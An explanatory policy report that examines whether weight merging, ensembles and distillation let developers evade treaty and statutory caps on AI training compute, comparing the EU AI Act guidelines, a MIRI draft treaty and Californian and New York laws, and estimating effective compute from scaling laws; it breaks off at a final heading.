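# Can a Treaty Limit on Training Compute Be Evaded by Combining AI Models, and How Could Capability Be Measured Instead?

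## What a compute threshold measures and what it means to combine models

A compute threshold sorts AI models by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, and the developer then has to evaluate the model and report serious incidents. A 2023 American executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Some draft treaties on advanced AI would go further and impose a compute cap, which forbids any training run above a set number of FLOP.

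Such rules best suit models that come from one large training run, but developers also average the internal numbers of several models into one, let a group of models answer together, or train a new model on an older one's output. A model built in these ways may be more capable than an inspector would expect from its own training run. A treaty that caps single runs could then let developers reach the capabilities it was meant to prevent through a series of lawful runs. How serious this problem is depends first on which operations count toward the cap.

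### Counting the operations

A language model is a very long list of numbers, its parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure. During training the model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), predicts each next token, and a training program adjusts the parameters to make the predictions better. For models of the usual design, a short formula gives the training compute to a good approximation:

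C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. Working out how to change each parameter afterwards takes about four more.

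For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens of text, C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

Training compute can also be calculated from the hardware used. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that speed, training the 70-billion-parameter model in a week would take about 4,450 chips. It would take more in practice, because real training runs reach only part of the rated speed.

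The formula has no term for the quality of the data or training method, or for where the starting weights came from. A developer who trains a finished model a little further, or who trains on text generated by someone else's model, enters only the new tokens under D, and nearly every difficulty with combined models stems from this omission.

### Why rule-makers chose compute, and the case against it

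The main reason to use a compute threshold is that training compute tracks capability on average. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on real tasks, though task performance improves less smoothly than loss. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025) gives the example of arithmetic in the models OpenAI built while developing GPT-3. The smaller models scored close to zero, and performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute.

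A developer knows N and D before training starts, so a regulator can demand precautions in advance, such as security against theft of the weights. To help verify compute use, a cloud company can check how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the customer's data or design. Larger training runs also cost more, so a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that chip rental costs roughly $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for one of 10^26, though they admit that the prices they use are optimistic.

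Heim and Koessler argue that training compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but because each correlation is imperfect they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They prefer it to the alternatives only for the opening stage of regulation. Capability tests need a model to test, and a developer may be able to shift a benchmark score without changing much else, whereas a developer who cuts compute while keeping the same architecture and training algorithm gets a weaker model. They would therefore use a compute threshold to trigger light duties, such as notifying a regulator and running evaluations, and base more burdensome restrictions on the results of those evaluations. They would count only pre-training, the large first run on general text, because scaling laws describe that stage and because recounting after every later adjustment would be impractical.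 Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, usually adds about 1 per cent to the compute, and the most they know of is about 14 per cent, apart from one small robotics model. Yet they also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be equivalent to as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They would allow for this when setting the threshold, which is workable if all developers gain roughly the same amount but much harder if a few can gain far more than others.

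*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) reaches the harsher conclusion that thresholds in their present form are likely to fail. Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing, because better data, distillation and extra computation at the time of use all raise performance without being counted as training compute. Over two years, the average score of the best models under 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to about 77 per cent on a public leaderboard, and the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion. These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as parameters, and a model 22 times smaller uses the same compute if it trains on 22 times as many tokens. Hooker's objection that the rules are unclear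 about ensembles is harder to answer. They don't make clear whether to count the compute of one model or of all the models combined, and counting only one may understate the risk, since ensembles are known to perform better. Hooker would replace the fixed number with a threshold that moves each year to catch the top 5 to 10 per cent of models on an index of several measures. That could work for choosing whom to audit, but probably not as a prohibition, because some models would always be in the top tenth.

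The two papers disagree less about the facts than about what a compute threshold is for. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy, but object that Hooker overlooks the limited function they intend for it. Later developments have mostly supported Hooker on the facts. The research group Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind jointly wrote that pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers have since added reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems at length. OpenAI's o1, at its high setting, scored 77 per cent on a test of difficult science questions, while GPT-4o, probably its underlying model, scored 48 per cent. Epoch AI's best guess is that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute.

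In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). He credits fast algorithmic progress. His colleague Sam McCandlish concluded that a 10^26 threshold on its own can miss capable models. Anthropic still supports a compute threshold, but since June it has favoured 10^25 for large developers, and it also wants attention paid to measured capability (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, 2026).

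### A filter and a cap

Most published defences of compute thresholds concern thresholds that trigger scrutiny. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes these as "simple and clean, albeit imprecise", a way to pre-select models for a closer look. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a late 2024 article in Transformer, describes a system in which regulators test every model above the threshold for dangerous capabilities, and any restrictions depend on the test results.

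In that arrangement, mistakes are tolerable. If the threshold catches a harmless model, its developer pays for some tests. Many harmless models may be caught. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, which would be inconvenient but manageable for a regulator with a small staff. Missing a dangerous model is worse, but other laws still apply to it and the regulator can lower the threshold the next year.

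A treaty cap has no second stage, so the compute count alone decides whether a training run may go ahead, and the treaty allows any dangerous model that falls below the limit. A filter only needs compute to track capability on average, but a cap's effectiveness depends on how capable a model anyone can build under the limit, and the average is a poor guide to that. The incentive to evade is also stronger. A company that stays under a reporting threshold avoids some tests and paperwork, whereas a state that evades a cap gains a model its rivals have promised not to build, and will accept considerable expense and awkward engineering to get it.

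An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, similarly distinguishes between kinds of agreement. It describes a hypothetical deal in which the United States and China declare large training runs to each other in advance and let monitors check them, with no limit on what either may build. The article calls this advance notice "a weaker bargain than a capability cap". It also separates three problems often lumped together as evasion. A secret cluster of chips is a problem of detection, and splitting one run among several firms or countries is a problem of accounting. Better algorithms are a third problem because they change what a fully compliant run can produce. Combining models is partly an accounting problem and partly an algorithmic one, since inspectors may see every run, find each within the limit, and still have to decide whether the runs together exceed what the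 limit was meant to allow.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, posted on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took the Anthropic figures as very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. That seems right, and it applies equally to combining models. If a technique makes a model behave as though it had three times its training compute, negotiators could in principle set the cap three times lower. If the factor were a hundred, or if nobody could estimate it, they would have no usable number for the cap.

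### Three ways to combine models

**Weight merging** combines the parameters of several models into one model. In the simplest version, the developer averages the corresponding parameters of models with identical structure, so the first parameter of the new model is the mean of the sources' first parameters. This takes very little compute compared with training. The merged model is the same size as each source and takes the same compute to run. The sources are usually copies of one base model (a model that has only been pre-trained) that were then trained further in different ways.

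An **ensemble** keeps the models separate. Each model receives the same question, and a small program combines their outputs, either by averaging the probabilities they give to each possible next token or by taking a vote on their finished answers. Ten models therefore need about ten times as much inference compute (the computation spent each time somebody uses the system) as one model. The term is not always used this way. Hooker describes ensembles as averaging weights at the time of use, which would make them merges in the sense above.

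In **distillation**, a student model trains on the outputs of one or more teacher models. Sometimes these outputs are ordinary text. In the classic form, the student learns to match the teacher's scores for all possible next tokens, which carry more information than the text alone because they show how likely each alternative was. Epoch AI points out that the result takes compute to train the student, train the teacher, and generate the teacher's outputs. Current policies typically count only the compute used to train the student.

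### Four test cases

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The 70-billion-parameter model from the calculation above would be legal, because training it takes 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly under the limit.

In **Case A, the merge**, a developer trains that model, makes ten copies, trains each copy on different material with a further 10^23 FLOP, and merges the ten. For a model of this size, 10^23 FLOP is enough to train each copy on about 240 billion extra tokens. This further training uses 12 per cent as much compute as the original run, which is heavy fine-tuning by Heim and Koessler's figures. Counting the original run, each copy uses 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP and stays under the cap, but the original run and the ten further runs together exceed it.

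In **Case B, the ensemble**, ten models, each trained separately with 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, answer as a group. Nobody trains the group, so it has no training run of its own for an inspector to measure.

**Case C, the old teacher.** A student model with 14 billion parameters trains on 1 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, about a twelfth of the cap. Its teacher was trained before the treaty with 10^25 FLOP, ten times the cap.

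**Case D, the taught student.** A student model trained with 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP learns from the ensemble in case B. The result is a single model that doesn't need the ensemble's tenfold compute to run.

| Case | Compute behind one model, counted alone (FLOP) | Training compute of all models involved (FLOP) | Multiple of the cap, if all count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.4 × 10^23 (base plus one copy's further training) | 1.84 × 10^24 | 1.8 |
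| B | 8.4 × 10^23 (each member) | 8.4 × 10^24 | 8.4 |
| C | 8.4 × 10^22 (student) | 1.01 × 10^25 | 10.1 |
| D | 8.4 × 10^23 (student) | 9.24 × 10^24 | 9.2 |

These totals leave out the compute the teachers use to produce outputs, which is substantial in case D. A prediction takes two operations per parameter per token. If all ten teachers have 70 billion parameters and score each of the student's 2 trillion tokens, together they use 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is more than three times the compute used to train the student and well over the cap, although none of it is training in the ordinary sense.

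## What existing rules and draft treaties say about combined models

The rule's definition of training determines whether an inspector may add the teachers' operations in case D to the student's total. None of the main laws and drafts has a definition that covers merges, ensembles and distilled models alike. The most detailed treaty draft measures each training run separately, while the European Union's rules include much more compute in the total.

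### The MIRI draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to submit the code, the data and a compute estimate in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. The largest cluster anyone could keep outside monitored facilities, sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to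 reach 10^24.

No treaty of this kind is in force. Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for one did not exist. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026), a MIRI paper, still treats such a treaty as an option that governments may want later.

Other proposals differ widely on where to put the limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several more. One, by Bilge, would reserve runs above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit all runs above 2.5 × 10^25. Miotti and Wasil would let only a multinational consortium exceed 10^24. Cass-Beggs and others would base limits on levels of risk instead of FLOP, which could in principle cover a combined model without counting FLOP, if someone could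 measure the risk.

The MIRI draft has a separate limit for existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues think it infeasible to stop people from running these models, so the treaty would allow it. But it would class any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training and ban post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. For a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train, that limit is 1 per cent of the original training compute, about the usual amount of fine-tuning, so its owner could adapt it but not substantially rebuild it.

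The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no clause on distillation, merging or ensembles, so whether it covers them depends on its definition of a training run. It defines a run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters through gradient-based methods (the step-by-step adjustment used in ordinary training) or through other kinds of search or learning. The limits apply to each run, and no article requires inspectors to add up the compute used in successive runs or in training earlier models.

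Under this definition the ensemble in case B is legal. Each of the ten models takes 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which is below the cap, so inspectors would have to approve all ten runs. Letting the models answer together changes no parameters and counts as ordinary use.

The old teacher in case C is also legal to run. Training its student takes 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to need approval but less than a tenth of the cap. Even if the developer had started from an old model's weights, the run would have stayed below the 10^23 limit on post-training. In case D, training the student takes 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and the teachers' much larger contribution again counts as ordinary use.

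The merge in case A is harder to classify, and the draft does not settle the question. Each copy's further training uses exactly 10^23 FLOP, and the draft prohibits only runs that exceed this figure. (According to the commentary, this lower limit is meant for pre-treaty models, but the article itself covers post-training in general.) Averaging the ten copies involves no learning, so it is hard to call a training run. A strict inspector could object that the definition includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches", in which a developer trains many variants of a model to find the best settings, and that training ten copies for a merge is much the same. On that view, the ten further runs count as a single run of 10^24 FLOP, ten times the post-training limit.

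Inspectors could also restrict runs above 10^22 FLOP to techniques on an approved list, and the coalition could leave distillation off that list. Article VIII also restricts research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds" and into splitting a single training run across several sites. These powers might stop cases C and D in practice, because inspectors would see the student's training data before the run began. They would be less effective against an ensemble or a merge of existing models, since neither needs a new run large enough to require approval.

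Scher and colleagues defend numerical caps partly because numbers prevent disputes over the meaning of qualitative language. Those disputes would return if American and Chinese inspectors had to judge what a training run within the legal limit is really for.

The draft treaty's technical body could test models trained within the limits and lower the limits if the models turned out too capable. Its director could make an urgent change at once, which would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both accepted it. This would help against later combined models, but not against the one that prompted the change. In a separate explanation of its thresholds, MIRI says it would prefer to limit capabilities directly and chose compute only because nobody can know a model's capabilities until after training, when it may be too late. Barnett points out that a model that takes 10,000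 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and that governments would find it prohibitively difficult to verify that every copy had been deleted.

MIRI acknowledges that negotiators who adopted the cap would be betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little to produce superintelligence with the algorithms and data quality available before the agreement. Distillation weakens the assumption about data quality, because old models above the cap would remain in use and could go on producing training data. Scher and colleagues warn more generally that an innovation that made much better use of fine-tuning or inference would be a major risk to the agreement, and that it might come with little notice.

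### What the European Union counts

The EU AI Act applies its threshold of 10^25 FLOP to the "cumulative" compute used for training. According to the Act's preamble, this includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model. It was unclear how the Act treated merging and distillation until July 2025, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its interpretation in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. An annex gives the general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

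The annex requires a developer who merges or averages models' weights to count the compute that trained all of those models. A developer who starts a new model from an existing model's weights must likewise count the compute that trained the existing one. Compute spent generating synthetic data also counts, unless the data is public. This includes discarded samples, so if a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 goes into the total.

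Compute used to train a distillation teacher or to generate public synthetic data does not count. The Commission exempts the latter because developers may be unable to tell synthetic data from other public material. The annex also excludes compute spent on tests, on failed experiments that only informed the researchers, and on training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during training.

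Inherited compute (the training compute of all the earlier models that went into a new one) therefore counts in full when the new model is built from the earlier models' weights. When the new model is trained on a teacher's outputs, only the compute used to produce those outputs counts. Prediction takes a third as many operations as training, so a teacher of the same size as its student, processing every training token once, adds a third to the student's count. The ten teachers in case D raise the total from 8.4 × 10^23 to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the teachers' own training counted as well, the total would be about 12 × 10^24 FLOP.

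In case C the teacher adds less to the combined count, which would reach 10^24 FLOP only if the teacher used about 460 billion parameters for every token it wrote. The amount it adds depends on its size and not on how long it was trained, so a small teacher trained for a very long time adds little, however much the student learns from it.

However, the Commission also acknowledges in the guidelines that distillation and merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. It therefore treats everything a company does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's "lifecycle". If a company distils its own large model into a small one, the small one may count as a version of the large one and be subject to the same duties, regardless of how much compute its own training used. But the student in case C has a substantial training run of its own, which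 could make it a new model, and the guidelines don't resolve which it is.

### When somebody else modifies the model

Under the guidelines, a second company that modifies the first company's model normally becomes responsible for the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the second company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model already classed as a systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

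The Commission set the threshold as a fraction of the original training compute because the compute needed to train on a given amount of new data grows with the size of the model. It expects a modification this large to change the model significantly, and acknowledges that few modifications are currently so large. One third looks high compared with the reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1, which brought a large gain but used, by Epoch AI's best guess, less than a tenth of the original compute. A second company doing that training would have stayed far below the threshold. However, the threshold is only indicative, and the Commission could directly apply the underlying test of whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

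The rules are least certain when outsiders merge models. People often download models that others have published and average them, which takes almost no compute. The guidelines support two readings of this case. If only the averaging counts as the modification, its compute falls far below the one-third threshold. If the annex's rule on merged weights applies, the compute used to make the other models might count too, and the total could easily exceed the threshold.

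### Capability as a second route into the EU rules

EU rules are stricter for models with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has them. The Commission can also apply the stricter rules to a model below that threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. A company whose model exceeds the threshold can argue for an exemption by presenting benchmark results and details of the design. A distilled student model that rivalled the best models could therefore come under the stricter rules even if regulators had not settled how to count its teacher's compute.

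This route suits a regulator who can examine a product on the market, but it would be harder to use in a treaty. The European Commission expects the level that counts as "high-impact" to rise as the best models improve. A treaty meant to stop that improvement would need a fixed level.

The European count is also imprecise, because developers may use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. A model reported at 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. This hardly matters for a rule that leads to further tests, but a state could exploit the same margin to exceed a cap.

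The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a September survey of compute rules, lists the European threshold as in force and finds that neither it nor the earlier American order attaches any duty to inference compute, so the compute used to run models together as an ensemble triggers no duty under either.

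### American laws, past and present

US Executive Order 14110 gave no guidance on whether fine-tuning or the compute of earlier models counted toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, and it was revoked before the government had to decide.

California's legislature passed a more elaborate rule, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. It also covered new models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The fine-tuning clause would not have applied to a model that began below the main threshold, however much training a developer added.

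An earlier draft, from May 2024, also covered models trained with enough compute that they could reasonably be expected to have "similar or greater performance" on common benchmarks to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Of all the American drafts, this one would have been the best suited to combined models, because its test included performance as well as operations. But the wording tied expected performance to the amount of compute used, so the developer of a distilled student model could have argued that its performance came from the teacher model and not from its own small training run. Legislators dropped the clause before the final vote. In his veto message, Newsom asked whether regulation should depend on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks.

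Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. One reader of MIRI's explanation cited this threshold to show how far the proposed treaty cap is below any now in law. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. This closes the gap in SB 1047, because a developer can no longer start just below the threshold and leave later training out of the count. SB 53 has no provision for counting a teacher model's compute.

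New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covers models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train. It also covers a model produced from one of these by "knowledge distillation" if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. Regulators don't have to add up the two models' FLOP, because the new model is covered on the basis of the one it was distilled from. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to follow California's law more closely. California's law has no distillation clause, so the amendments may remove New York's, but treaty drafters could still use it as a model.

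### Which gaps have closed

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos checked Executive Order 14110, the AI Act and SB 1047 against four techniques that raise capability without a matching rise in counted compute: fine-tuning, reusing one model to train another (which includes distillation), model expansion, and using more inference compute. In model expansion, a developer adds new, untrained parameters to a finished model and continues training. The larger model learns faster than it would from scratch, and the paper cites compute savings of 20 to 76 per cent.

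They judged that the AI Act probably already counted fine-tuning compute, and that it would probably add together the compute from the two stages of training an expanded model. The Commission's guidelines have since confirmed both points by including the compute used to train any weights a developer reuses. Neither the guidelines nor SB 53 adjusts for the compute that expansion saves. If expansion halves the compute needed for a given level of performance, an expanded model can match a larger training run while its correctly reported total remains below the threshold.

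Pistillo and Villalobos found that neither the executive order nor the AI Act addressed distillation. A developer could train a student from a teacher below the threshold, or could train a teacher above it, never release it, and sell only the student. They noted that the second route would depend heavily on how thoroughly regulators verified compute reports and whether they checked for unreleased models. They recommended that the rules cover a student whenever its teacher exceeded the threshold, which is close to what New York's legislature wrote. The Commission considered the same problem but left the teacher's training out of the count, making the gap a deliberate exemption in Europe, though the rule on private synthetic data limits it. Under a treaty, the unreleased teacher would itself be illegal if trained after the treaty began, so the remaining concern is teachers that already exist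 or stay below the cap.

Pistillo and Villalobos also proposed a minimum below which fine-tuning would not count. From published scaling data they calculated that about 14.4 per cent more training compute lowers a model's loss by 2 per cent, roughly the smallest improvement that stands out from random variation. They rounded this up to 15 per cent. Neither the EU nor California adopted the idea for a developer's own models, where all later training counts. Counting everything is simpler, and it prevents a developer from avoiding the count by making many small additions that would each fall below the minimum, although Pistillo and Villalobos would have prevented this too, by adding the small additions together.

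Their last gap, inference compute, remains open everywhere.

### The four cases under each rule

Cases A to D assume a cap of 10^24 FLOP. To compare the laws fairly, the table multiplies the cases' FLOP figures by ten for the EU and by a hundred for the two American states, so that the main training run in cases A, B and D always uses 84 per cent of the threshold. "Caught" means the compute rule applies to the finished system.

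| Case | MIRI draft (10^24) | EU AI Act with the 2025 guidelines (10^25) | California SB 53 (10^26) | New York RAISE Act, text of June 2025 (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the merge | Unclear: each run is within its limit, but inspectors might treat the ten as one search | Caught: all merged weights count, 1.8 times the threshold | Unclear: later modifications count, but perhaps not those made to the other nine copies | Unclear: no rule for adding the copies together |
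| B, the ensemble | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| C, the old teacher | Missed, though inspectors could refuse the run | Missed, unless the teacher is very large or the student counts as a version of it | Missed | Caught, narrowly |
| D, the taught student | Missed, though inspectors could refuse the run | Probably caught if the teachers' outputs are private, 3.6 times the threshold | Missed | Missed |

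Whether New York's law covers the student in case C depends on the price of compute. Scaled up a hundredfold, the student takes 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, that costs about $5.9 million, just over the law's $5 million minimum. Their estimate is optimistic, so the real cost would probably be further above the minimum, but cheaper chips could later bring it below. The student in case D is not covered because none of its ten teachers exceeds the threshold, so it has no regulated parent, even though it draws on more training compute than the student of a single teacher just over the threshold.

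The European entry for case D is "probably" because the teachers score existing text rather than write new text, and the annex refers to compute used to generate synthetic data. Scores for every possible next token are arguably model-generated data, and the general rule about counting all contributing compute also supports counting the teachers' compute, but the Commission gives no example of this kind.

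None of the four rules covers an ensemble, because each applies to a model or a training run, and an ensemble is neither. European regulators could still examine a product built on an ensemble, and the strictest duties would apply if any model in the ensemble qualified by itself. Extending the rules to ensembles would require a legal definition of when several models become one system, which is hard to write because many ordinary products already send a user's question to more than one model.

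## Theory: expressing a combined model as an equivalent training run

To apply a compute cap to an ensemble or a merge, an inspector needs a single compute figure for it. One approach is to estimate how much compute an ordinary training run would take to produce a single model that performs as well, however the developer built the combined system. If a merge performs like a single model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, inspectors could treat it as a run of that size. This estimate requires a curve that relates compute to performance, and researchers have studied the curve for loss most closely.

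### From parameters and data to compute

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They found that this formula described the final loss well:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is a floor on the loss, because even a perfect predictor can't always guess a writer's next word. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra from having too little data. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results.

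A developer with a fixed compute budget C has to divide it between parameters and data, since C ≈ 6ND. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the calculation. Replacing D with C/(6N) leaves N as the only choice, and setting the derivative to zero gives the best model size, which grows as C^(β/(α+β)). With that size, the second and third terms shrink at the same rate as the budget grows, which gives a short form:

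L(C) = E + K/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β)

K is another constant. The short form describes a run with the best balance of model size and data for a given budget, and a badly balanced run does worse. Hoffmann and colleagues compared two models that each took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Gopher had 280 billion parameters, while Chinchilla had 70 billion and trained on four times as much data. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on a broad exam-style test, and Gopher scored 60.0 per cent.

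The original constants were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Correcting the constants raises γ from about 0.155 to about 0.178.

With γ rounded to 0.15, ten times the compute multiplies the loss above the floor by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71, and a hundred times the compute only halves it. A technique that cuts the loss above the floor by just 10 per cent is therefore equivalent to doubling the compute. This is why the gain from combining models can look so large when expressed in FLOP, even if the combining itself takes little compute.

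### Reading the curve backwards

Effective compute comes from inverting this curve. An evaluator first trains several models of different sizes with one fixed reference method and draws the curve of performance against compute. The evaluator then measures the combined model and reads off the compute at which the reference curve reaches the same performance. If the measure is loss, the formula is:

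effective compute = (K/(L − E))^(1/γ)

Benchmark scores can replace loss, but with a different curve. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses the same idea to compare techniques. It defines a technique's compute-equivalent gain as C′/C, where C is the training compute of a model that the technique improves, and C′ is the training compute the model would have needed to perform that well without it. A gain of 5 means the technique improves performance as much as multiplying training compute by five.

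Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so many of their figures are lower bounds taken from published results. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20 times. As Davidson and colleagues warn, this doesn't make Toolformer equal to GPT-3 in general.

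### Case A, with invented scores

The merge in case A starts from a base model that took 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide a scale on which to place the result. They combine many benchmarks into one capability score, on which GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65, and find that the score S rises roughly in a straight line with the natural logarithm of training compute F:

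S = k ln F + b

The slope k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the training method. For three families of Meta's LLaMA models, k averages 0.168.

Suppose the base model was an ordinary product of the reference method and scores 1.50, and the merged model scores 1.62 (both scores are invented). The difference of 0.12 is a little less than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Dividing 0.12 by k gives 0.714, and e^0.714 ≈ 2.04. The merged model's effective compute is therefore 2.04 × 8.4 × 10^23, or about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, well above the treaty's cap of 10^24.

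The merged model's effective compute is 1.8 times the 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP used to produce any one copy, but only 0.93 times the 1.84 × 10^24 FLOP used across all eleven runs. On these invented scores, the developer would have done slightly better to spend the whole amount on one large run, so the merge is worthwhile only because the treaty forbids that run.

The result is also sensitive to measurement error, because the formula turns a small difference in score into a multiple of compute. An error of 0.05 in the merged model's score would change its effective compute by about a third.

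### Recycled models under a cap

Matthew Barnett applied similar reasoning to whole generations of models in Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023). He defines a model's adjusted compute, A, as the compute it would have taken to reach the same performance from scratch. The benefit of recycling is the ratio of A to C, the compute the developer actually used for the latest run. If each new model learns from the outputs of the one before, then:

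A(new) = C(new) + q × A(old)

Here q is the share of the old model's adjusted compute that the new model recovers, between 0 and 1. If compute budgets grow by a factor r with each generation, A/C settles at r/(r − q). At the growth rate of 4.2 times a year that Barnett used, the ratio can't exceed about 1.3, even when q is 1. Each new run is so much larger than the last that the recovered compute adds little, and he concluded that recycling would bring only modest gains.

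That conclusion depends on training runs growing, and a treaty cap stops that growth. If every run is the same size, r equals 1 and the ratio settles at 1/(1 − q). A developer who recovers half of the old model's compute each time approaches the performance of a single run at twice the cap. One who recovers 90 per cent approaches ten times the cap, reaching about four times after five generations. This is consistent with Barnett's own table, where the slowest case, with budgets growing by only 1.3 times a year, gives a maximum benefit of 4.1.

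Better algorithms reduce the gain from recycling, because an old model made by inferior methods contributes less to a new one. If methods improve sixfold between generations, r is in effect 6, and recycling adds less than 20 per cent even at q = 0.9. But the improvement in methods then weakens the cap far more than recycling could. Matthew Barnett also considers reusing the old model's weights instead of its outputs, and expects this to work worse over many generations because it keeps the old architecture.

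His formula treats q as constant and has no term for the size of the new model. In Case C, the student has 14 billion parameters and its teacher took 10^25 FLOP, so by the formula the student passes the cap if it recovers just 9.2 per cent of the teacher's compute. The scaling law suggests that the student's size limits how much it can recover. A teacher's outputs act like better or more plentiful data, which can shrink the law's data term, but the parameter term depends only on the student's size. Even with unlimited data, a 14-billion-parameter model would match a single well-balanced run of only about 10^24 FLOP, using the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, or about 9 × 10^24 using the original constants. The two sets of constants were fitted to largely the same data, but one puts the limit near the cap and the other puts it about nine times higher. Both figures assume that students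 trained on a teacher's outputs follow a law fitted to models trained on ordinary text, which only experiments can check.

### Effective compute as a legal limit

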